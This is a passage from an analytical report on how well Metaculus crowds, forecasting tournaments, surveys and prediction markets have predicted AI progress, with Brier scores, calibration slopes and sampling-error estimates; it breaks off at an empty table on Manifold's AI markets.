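One reader of the analysis said that, at face value, this meant updating was useless and even made predictions worse. The same reader suggested that people might both update more and be more biased on subjects they care about. Another suggestion in the comments was that forecasters might be reading evidence from only one side, so that more reading would take them further from the truth. Several people, including Grilo, thought that forecasts on hard questions might simply both move more and score worse.

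The last explanation is enough by itself to produce a correlation between excess movement and the Brier score, as the earlier example of two coin tosses shows. A perfect forecaster starts at 25% for two heads. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50%, and the whole path has excess movement of 0.125 whatever the second toss is. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the excess is −0.125. The Brier score of the forecasts made before each toss averages 0.28 when the first toss is heads and 0.03 when it is tails. The correlation between excess movement and the Brier score is therefore 0.82, even though the forecaster is perfect.

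(The p-value of 0.04 is also weaker than it looks. Grilo compared the Brier score with 17 different measures, so one result like this among the AI questions would be unsurprising.)

A better check on whether updating helps would be to freeze each forecast halfway through its question's life and compare its later score with the live forecast's. Metaculus's overall record suggests the live forecasts would score better. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, its community predictions scored about 0.126 when averaged over each question's life, but 0.092 at resolution (lower is better).

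### Does one change predict the next?

Another test of forecasts is whether yesterday's change predicts today's. For a good forecaster, the correlation should be zero. A negative correlation means changes tend to reverse, which suggests noise or overreaction. A positive one means they tend to continue, which suggests slow updating.

Random noise alone can produce reversals. Suppose the published number is a sound forecast plus a new random error each day. An error that pushes the number up today will usually be gone tomorrow. If real news moves the forecast by a typical amount s each day and the error has a typical size of σ, the correlation between one day's change and the next is −σ²/(s² + 2σ²). If the errors are half as large as the news, the correlation is −0.17.

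Slow updating has the opposite effect. Metaculus users return to a question on different days, so one announcement can push the median up for a week. The two effects can cancel out, so a correlation of zero doesn't rule out either. Looking two or three days ahead helps, because a one-day error no longer affects the correlation.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* applied this test to about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. In general, a rise one day predicted a fall the next. On the largest questions, though, the correlation between one day's change and the next was around +0.1, so a rise of 2 points would predict a further rise of about 0.2 points. At two days, the effect vanished or slightly reversed. The author described having to torture the data to find any momentum, and had little confidence that it applied to any particular question.

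The post grew out of Scott Alexander's complaint that Metaculus forecasts seemed to creep steadily in one direction. One reader answered with a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a 0 within ten days. Its price should start at 65% and fall every day until a 0 comes up. A good forecast of whether a lab will claim AGI by December likewise falls in most weeks. An analyst who studies only questions still open, or leaves out the final jump to 100%, can therefore wrongly conclude that the forecasts have momentum.

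Daily correlations are also a weak test. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave new evidence 85% of its proper weight. With 100 forecast histories, their movement test detected this error 63% of the time, compared with 14% for a one-day correlation test. They expect correlation tests to do better when people overreact and then correct themselves in the next period.

Many pricing errors last much longer than that. When Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets on Manifold, traders reversed only a quarter of the resulting price change in the first week, or about 4% a day. A reversal that slow would be almost undetectable in daily price changes, even though the price stayed wrong for weeks.

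### Reversals and delays in real-money markets

In the largest study of daily changes in real-money prices, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University analyzed data from the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign, covering more than 2,500 markets on four exchanges. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), they found that prices in the national presidential markets often reversed in the short term, and that these markets were less efficient than markets on more obscure questions. They suggest that attention and speculation led traders to overreact to news and then correct themselves.

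DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, one day's price change was negatively correlated with the next. If the 58% includes correlations of any size, it is roughly what chance would produce, so it isn't clear evidence of overreaction. The usual way of calculating the correlation is biased slightly downward in short series. Over five weeks of daily prices, a market whose changes are completely unrelated has about a 57% chance of showing a negative correlation.

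The comparison between exchanges is more convincing. Contracts on the same presidential race should respond to the same news, yet Clinton told DL News that their daily changes were "largely unrelated". He concluded that much of the volatility came from traders reacting to one another. The prices of Harris and Trump contracts should add up to $1, but they didn't on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Some of those gaps may have been too small to cover a trader's fees. One of the four exchanges, PredictIt, also limited each trader to $850 per contract, which made it hard to close a gap there.

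Prices can be noisy from day to day and still forecast better than the alternatives. Crane and Strumpf calculated Brier scores for daily forecasts of the national race and got 0.166 to 0.185 for the four markets without such a limit, and 0.241 to 0.252 for three models based on polls. But the national race had only one outcome, so any forecaster who leaned further toward Trump would score better.

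Not every price jump reverses. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, studied individual trades on Polymarket around three events in the 2024 US presidential campaign. Most of the price jump after the Biden–Trump debate reversed, while the change after the assassination attempt on Trump lasted.

In basketball markets, prices moved too little at first. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) matched Kalshi's prices for 1,438 NBA games with a minute-by-minute record of play. They estimated each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price and the state of play, then compared changes in that estimate with changes in the price. When the estimate rose by 10 points within a minute, the price rose by only about 6.4. The price then kept rising for several minutes.

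The delay was longest when something eye-catching happened, such as a lead change, in a market with little trading. The drift was too small to cover the difference between the buying and selling prices, so traders could not easily profit from it. Some of the drift may come from measurement. Errors in the estimated chance of winning would make the price response look too small, and the reversal of a brief, random price change would look like a delayed correction.

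No one seems to have published a test of either kind on AI contracts alone. The monthly contracts on the best AI model probably have more in common with basketball than with the election, since traders can check a public ranking at any time and there isn't much money in the market. That would suggest that prices adjust slowly after a new model appears. A contract on AGI has no such ranking, and traders have to argue about what each announcement means, so overreaction seems more likely there.

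### Was the fall in the AGI median foreseeable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the Metaculus crowd had been predictably slow to update. After its median date for AGI fell in April 2022, he wrote on Facebook that a slightly better Bayesian spends life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" after making the same update years before. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) quotes the post, in which he also wondered whether the crowd's forecast would be saner if it were asked to predict its own forecast three years later. When the median fell again soon afterward, he counted it as a successful prediction.

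Metaculus user Jotto999 and several others objected that Yudkowsky had no record of scored forecasts and had never published his own probabilities for AGI. A defender replied that in December 2021, when the crowd's median was about 2052, Yudkowsky had at least argued that AGI would probably arrive well before 2050. He said this publicly before the median fell, but it could mean a 60% chance or a 95% chance, and nobody can score it against the crowd without knowing which.

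Both sides were arguing about a median date, and even a good forecaster can expect their median to move earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that progress is fast, with AGI equally likely at any time from 2025 to 2035, and a 55% chance that it is slow, with AGI equally likely at any time from 2045 to 2065. The median is late 2046. Next month the forecaster will learn which is true, and the median will become either 2030 or 2055. Weighted by their probabilities, those two dates average to late 2043, three years earlier than today's median. This expected shift doesn't mean the forecast is wrong. The probability of AGI by 2040 will become either 100% or 0%, and its expected value is the same 45% the forecaster gives now.

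Yudkowsky's complaint is stronger if it is about the probability of AGI by a fixed date. Under the constant-hazard assumption, the April move raised the chance of weakly general AI within ten years from 29% to 50%. The crowd made a mistake if 29% was too low given what everyone already knew. But even a perfect forecast that starts at 29% can have up to a 58% chance of reaching 50% at some point, because half of the forecasts that reach 50% must come true and only 29% of all the forecasts do. A later rise to 50% is therefore only modest evidence that someone who said the crowd's forecast was too low was right.

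One critic gave an 80% chance that, at some point in the next three years, the AGI median would move at least five years earlier, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened within about a year. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and then March 2038. Slowness to accept good news about AI wouldn't alone explain why the median moved seven years later in two months. Over a longer period, the median moved in the direction Yudkowsky predicted, and it was in the early 2030s by 2025. Since the question still hasn't resolved, this shows only that the crowd came closer to his view.

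The fall in April 2022 may have come mainly from new forecasters joining rather than from existing ones changing their minds. On one of the AGI questions, about 60 new forecasters arrived within a few days, increasing the crowd by about 20%. If theirs were the newest forecasts, Metaculus would have given them about four fifths of the total weight. The published median could then have moved by years even if none of the earlier forecasters changed their dates. A good Bayesian forecasting AGI can't be expected to allow for changes in who is forecasting on Metaculus.

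One of the critics conceded that Metaculus was full of glaring inconsistencies and that its medians sometimes moved predictably, even after allowing for skewed distributions. At one point its AGI forecast implied a 4% chance that AGI already existed. He blamed a lack of time, since nearly all forecasters were unpaid and only 601 had more than 1,000 points, which one person had reached by forecasting on just six questions.

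This supports the narrower claim that a careful person could sometimes beat the crowd on a neglected question, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky had done so. Anyone who noticed the impossible 4% could improve the forecast a little by removing it, but doing so would move the median later and wouldn't help predict whether AGI will come in 2035 or 2060.

A crowd's forecasts can keep moving toward yours even when yours are less accurate. *Rational predictions often update predictably* gives the example of ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and an overconfident forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on each of those the crowd gradually rises from 90% toward 100%, so the forecaster seems to have been ahead of it nine times out of ten. But the forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, which is worse than the 0.090 for the crowd's original forecasts (lower is better).

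## How accurate have crowd forecasts about AI been?

Since 2021, crowds have often underestimated how well AI systems would do on benchmarks and sometimes overestimated other changes, such as growth in public concern about AI. Their accuracy scores depend heavily on which questions an analyst includes and at what point while a question is open the analyst samples the forecast. Most of the scored questions had horizons of three years or less, shorter than most of these crowds expected to wait for AGI.

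### What forecasters in 2022 expected by 2025

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier contests. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025.

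Four of the results concerned AI milestones. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition math problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
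| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The three benchmark figures seem to be the probabilities each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a calibrated group's figures would average about 50%, because half of all results would beat its median forecast. The superforecasters' figures average 12% and the experts' 30%. If the three results are independent, a calibrated group would have an under 1% chance of all its figures being 20.1% or lower, as the superforecasters' were, and about an 8% chance of all being 43.5% or lower, as the experts' were. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' benchmark errors, but it is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters'.

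The results weren't independent, though, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If the four milestones were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If fast progress would have brought all four together, the implied chance could be as high as 2.3%, their probability for the Olympiad result alone. The errors in the table may therefore reflect one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

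Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but they did not outperform the trend rule.

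Many of those questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit a no-change rule. That rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than people expected. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

### One year ahead

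The website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the superforecasters of 2022.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of including the outcome.

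| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that included the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software tasks) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer-use tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
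| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was closer than a no-change forecast on every question except the last. It was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. About 77% of the 906 intervals included the outcome, close to the 80% that their authors intended. But all 906 concern the same seven outcomes, so they provide much less evidence of calibration than 906 separate questions would. (Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome upward from 66.3% after publication, so the share in that row may be out of date.)

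Some of the misses came from the survey's background information. It gave 35% as the best Cybench score, although a government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Its revenue figure relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. A better starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, so most of the revenue error came from underestimating growth.

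The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath combines two groups of respondents whose own medians were both wrong. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. That was already above the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. The median from before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median from after it was about 10 points too high.

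The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons of mass destruction. Epoch AI counted all three as yes, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. But AI Digest had said in 2025 that it would not be able to resolve the weapons question, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question, the score is 0.14.

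Metaculus also listed some of the survey's questions, but hardly anyone answered them. In February 2025, Metaculus' *AI Survey* showed three to five forecasters on each of four benchmark questions. The median forecasts were all below the eventual outcomes. They were furthest below on FrontierMath, where the median was 14% even though OpenAI had already reported 24%.

Doing well one year doesn't guarantee good forecasts the next. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made new forecasts in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative.

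### Milestones that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute doesn't seem to have published an overall accuracy score for the panel, but at least two of its forecasts already look too low.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) includes forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The rise from 1.5 hours was about five sixths of the increase the experts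 expected by the end of the year.

In an earlier survey wave, forecasters predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of hard problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). If the chance of a first such result were the same each year, it would be about 6% a year, so a result in the first year or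 two would be earlier than the panel's forecast suggested.

The METR and LiveCodeBench Pro results can't show how often the panel is wrong in each direction. A forecast for 2030 is known to be too low as soon as results exceed it, but no one can know it was too high until 2030. Early reports about a panel like this will therefore mostly be of underestimates, even if its forecasts are good.

A July 2026 copy of Metaculus's question list shows a median forecast of 96.5%, from 755 forecasters, for the best score on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test before 2027. The middle half of the distribution ran from 94.4% to 98.3%. This narrow range suggests that scores were already near the maximum by July 2026, so a forecast made while scores were still low would be a much better test of the crowd's foresight.

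### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus

The newest published analyses of Metaculus's overall accuracy on AI seem to date from 2023. In March of that year, Vasco Grilo reported in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 on all questions. He described the AI forecasts as close to random because always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

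Metaculus replied with an analysis of its own, which pooled four AI-related categories.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 64 | 88 |
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction was a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%. For the continuous questions, the baseline assigned probability evenly over the range each question allowed. Lower scores are better in both columns.

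The 0.237 and 0.207 figures are both averages over the time each question was open, so most of the difference between them comes from the choice of questions. Metaculus's track-record page had 46 resolved yes-or-no questions in the narrow category. If all 46 were among the 64 Metaculus questions that averaged 0.207, and the 46 averaged 0.237, the other 18 must have averaged about 0.13. Nobody has a principled way to decide whether a question about funding for AI companies, for example, belongs in a test of how well people forecast AI.

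The time of evaluation matters almost as much. The narrow category scored 0.237 over the whole life of its questions but 0.198 at resolution, when forecasters had the most information. An analyst could therefore correctly report 0.198, 0.207 or 0.237 for the same crowd. The average over a question's life is more useful to someone who visits the site on an ordinary day, because the score at resolution mostly reflects whether forecasters noticed what had already happened.

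Metaculus also objected to calling a score of 0.207 close to chance. If an event has probability p, a forecaster who correctly gives p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This equals 0.207 when p is about 29% or 71%, and is higher in between.

| True chance of yes | Expected Brier score of a perfectly calibrated forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 |
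| 40% or 60% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

A high score can therefore mean the questions were hard. Metaculus simulated outcomes for its 64 questions, assuming the community's average forecasts were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207.

That simulation shows that the data are compatible with good calibration, but forecasts can be calibrated without being informative, as Ben's uniform 40% forecasts were. The share of questions that resolve yes is a fairer baseline than 50%. In Grilo's AI sample that share was 36.5%, and always forecasting it would have scored 0.232. Nobody knew the share in advance, but many people could have guessed that fewer than half of the proposed events would happen. A score of 0.207 is only modestly better than this baseline, and 0.237 is slightly worse.

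The community did better relative to the baseline on the continuous questions. Metaculus resampled the questions many times and found a less than 0.1% chance that luck alone could explain the gap between 0.096 and 0.172. But the baseline, which spreads probability evenly over a question's range, is very weak. If a question allows any date up to 2100, almost anyone can beat a forecast that treats 2027 and 2093 as equally likely.

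The Metaculus Prediction did better than the community prediction on the yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the continuous ones. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions where it did worst, and that making an overconfident forecast more confident makes it worse.

### Scores by horizon, and their sampling error

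The same track-record page let users choose how long before resolution to score the forecasts. Grilo posted the results for March 2023.

| Time of forecast | All questions: community | AI questions: community | AI questions: Metaculus Prediction | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 |
| 1 month before | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 40 |
| 6 months before | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 21 |
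| 1 year before | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 |
| 3 years before | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 1 |

The community's forecasts on AI questions score steadily worse as the horizon lengthens, and by six months they do about as badly as forecasting 50% on every question. There are too few questions to conclude from this how far ahead the crowd can forecast AI.

To estimate the sampling error, suppose a calibrated forecaster says 20% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. The average Brier score will be about 0.20, and the squared errors on individual questions will have a standard deviation of about 0.19. Rounding that to 0.2 and dividing by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error of the average. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the score.

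| Community score | Questions | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.207 (Metaculus's larger set) | 64 | 0.025 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| 0.198 (at resolution) | 46 | 0.029 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 0.240 (6 months before) | 21 | 0.044 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| 0.254 (1 year before) | 13 | 0.055 | 0.15 to 0.36 |

The one-year figure is so uncertain that the crowd could have been as good as Metaculus's average at that horizon or much worse than a coin flip. Even the larger set's 0.207 is only about 1.7 standard errors below 0.25. Metaculus was right that 0.207 isn't evidence of forecasting by chance, but its claim that the yes-or-no forecasts "robustly" beat the baseline was too strong.

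The rows also don't cover the same questions. Only a question that stayed open for at least a year can have a score from a year before resolution, so that row leaves out 33 of the 46 AI questions. Across the whole site, questions that stayed open longer were somewhat less likely to resolve yes, which makes a good Brier score easier to get. The Metaculus Prediction scored better a year ahead (0.107) than at resolution (0.128). Forecasters can't really have known more a year earlier, so the different mix of questions is a more likely explanation. It could also explain some or all of the community's apparent decline.

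A better analysis would take only the questions that were open for at least a year and score each at several horizons, so that the horizons are compared on the same questions. With 13 questions, it still wouldn't settle much.

### Which way did earlier forecasts err?

In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus and offered prize money for good forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. For each of those 69, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when the question closed.

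Forecasts on the AI questions had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 on all of the site's resolved continuous questions. In this version of the score, higher is better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average might be low because the AI questions were harder, or because they attracted less careful forecasting despite the prizes.

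Overall, the forecasts showed no bias toward fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. They were too low on benchmark scores and too high on computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high on economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though that difference could be due to chance. Prieto doubted that all of these were good measures of AI progress. For example, the list of top supercomputers consists mostly of machines used for work other than AI.

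Prieto also found no relationship between accuracy and the time from a question's close to its resolution. This doesn't fit well with the steady decline in Grilo's table, and is another reason not to rely on it. But Prieto compared horizons of under a year with horizons of about two years, so his result doesn't show that accuracy doesn't decline over ten years.

An earlier review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), found a slight bias in the opposite direction from the recent benchmark surprises. It used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 yes-or-no questions about AI developments, these forecasts implied about 17.5 yes answers, but only 11 occurred. If the questions were independent and the forecast probabilities were correct, the chance of 11 or fewer yes answers would be 2.5%.

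Dillon called this weak evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress. The questions weren't independent, so chance could explain the gap more easily than the 2.5% suggests. The median horizon was also only 77 days, and some events didn't happen for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. In some cases nobody seems to have tried to beat the benchmark, and in one a team met the technical requirement but didn't submit the result to a journal, which the question also required.

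The Brier score of 0.2027 didn't reveal this possible bias, because it was almost identical to the 0.2032 expected from perfectly calibrated forecasts. An average score can look right even if the crowd gives too much probability to yes, so it helps to count the outcomes as well.

Dillon found a clearer problem on questions that asked for a quantity. The outcome fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution on only 2 of 16 questions. A calibrated crowd would average 8, and would have about a 0.2% chance of getting 2 or fewer if the questions are independent. The crowd was overconfident, but it did not lean toward fast or slow progress, since eight outcomes implied faster or riskier progress than forecast and eight implied the reverse.

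Some forecasts of benchmark scores soon proved too low. In a forecasting contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized in 2021, the forecast for the best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 was 12.7%. The best model scored about 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters had thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in Steinhardt's later comparison of several groups, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. A good general forecasting record therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to forecast AI progress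 accurately, at least while benchmark scores were rising unusually fast.

### From short questions to distant milestones

In March 2023, Metaculus could score forecasts made five years before resolution on only eight questions of any kind. Their average Brier score was 0.278, which is almost uninformative with so few questions. Only one AI question had a forecast from three or more years before resolution. Many more have resolved since then, but forecasts on a question that opened in 2020 are still too recent to test accuracy over fifteen years.

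Adding more questions would reduce the uncertainty less than if the questions were independent, because the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. If the squared errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for AI questions, but if it is 0.1, Metaculus's 64 questions are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and the standard error of its average squared error of 0.207 rises from 0.025 to about 0.07. Even a thousand such questions would be equivalent to fewer than 10 independent ones.

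Asking the questions in different years helps more, because the pace of progress differs from year to year. This is one reason AI Digest's annual survey is useful, even though each edition has only about a dozen questions.

Another problem with date questions is that the first to resolve are those where the event came early. Suppose a calibrated crowd forecasts 100 unrelated milestones, each with the constant 5% yearly hazard from the earlier example and thus a median wait of 13.9 years. After three years, about 14 will have happened, all of them more than a decade before the crowd's median. An analyst who looked only at those 14 would wrongly conclude that the crowd had predicted dates that were far too late.

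Dillon found this pattern on Metaculus. Seven of 41 date questions had resolved, six of them before the crowd's median date. He corrected for it by checking how many of all 41 the crowd had expected to resolve by then. The crowd had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and its forecasts implied that roughly 6 to 8 of the 11 would have done so, but only 4 had. The full set therefore suggested that the crowd had, if anything, expected progress too early, although the resolved questions alone had suggested that it expected progress too late.

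One could use forecasters' short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters who do well can be given more weight. According to the paper, nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, because AGI arrives at most once.

So far, people who expect AGI soon haven't scored clearly better or worse on short-term questions than those who don't. In AI Digest's survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

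The survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks, but those with later dates for human-level AI did just as well as the rest, so this accuracy doesn't show that the group's median date of 2030 is on track. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes only that it "would naively indicate" this. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter, and so give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart.

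The next large test is due in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1.

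## Are market prices on AI questions well calibrated?

Nobody seems to have published a calibration study of real-money AI contracts. The largest study of the exchanges that list them covers politics, sports and four other subjects, and its results vary too much by subject to apply to AI. The available evidence on AI contracts is less direct and comes from Manifold's AI markets, research on contracts about single companies or with deadlines, and simple arithmetic about the cost of holding a position for years.

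### Le's calibration slopes

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on about 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

If prices are calibrated, the intercept a is 0 and the calibration slope b is 1. The intercept is negative when YES contracts win less often than their prices imply. The slope is above 1 when prices are too close to 50%, and below 1 when they are too extreme.

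Take a political contract that trades at 70 cents about a week before it resolves. Its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Le's slope for political contracts at that horizon is 1.83. Multiplying log-odds by 1.83 is the same as raising the odds to the power of 1.83, which gives 4.7 to 1, or about 83%. (This takes the intercept to be zero.)

Across all subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, the slope averages 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes and 1.32 more than a month before closing, but it varies a lot by subject.

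| Subject (Kalshi) | Last hour | 1 to 2 days | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

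The estimates are much less precise than 353 million trades would suggest, because all the trades in a contract share one outcome. When Le grouped trades by event, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in the slopes was noise. Even these larger standard errors may be too small for politics. The slopes were highest for Electoral College contracts, but the data include only one presidential election, and its contracts on different states would tend to be right or wrong together.

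The results for politics were similar on the two exchanges. Polymarket's average slope was 1.45 for politics, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto. The results for large trades were less similar. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades. On Polymarket, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

AI is not one of Le's categories, and Le left the large "Other" group, which includes technology launches on Polymarket, out of the comparison. The slope for AI can't be reliably estimated from the other categories, because Le's predictions of one subject's slopes from the others were poor. Based on the slopes for contracts more than a month away, a 70-cent AI contract would imply a 69% chance of the event if AI behaved like entertainment and an 81% chance if it behaved like sports.

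Le's results have two further limits when applied to AI milestones. Le excluded trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where many contracts on AGI within a year or two would trade. Le's "over a month" category also groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have three years left.

### Contracts about a single company

Many AI contracts name a company or one of its models. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) compares such "single-name" contracts on Kalshi with contracts on subjects such as inflation and stock indices, using 41.6 million trades from 478,167 markets. On single-name contracts, buyers overpaid for YES at every price level, including prices near 50 cents.

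That is a negative intercept, and it changes what Le's slopes would imply. With a slope of 1.32 and no intercept, a 70-cent price implies a probability of about 75%. An intercept of −0.27 lowers that to 70%, which matches the price. At 10 cents, the same intercept lowers the implied probability from 5% to 4%, further below the price. So for an AI contract about one company, a low price is probably too high whichever effect is stronger, while a high price could be too high or too low.

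*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the same thing for low-priced contracts in a sample of over 300,000 Kalshi contracts of all kinds. They won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while high-priced contracts earned a small profit.

### Manifold's AI markets

The post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports separate figures for AI, though only for play-money markets. It uses a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the market's Brier score to the Brier score from always forecasting the topic's base rate. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who always forecasts the base rate gets 0.

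| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at the midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
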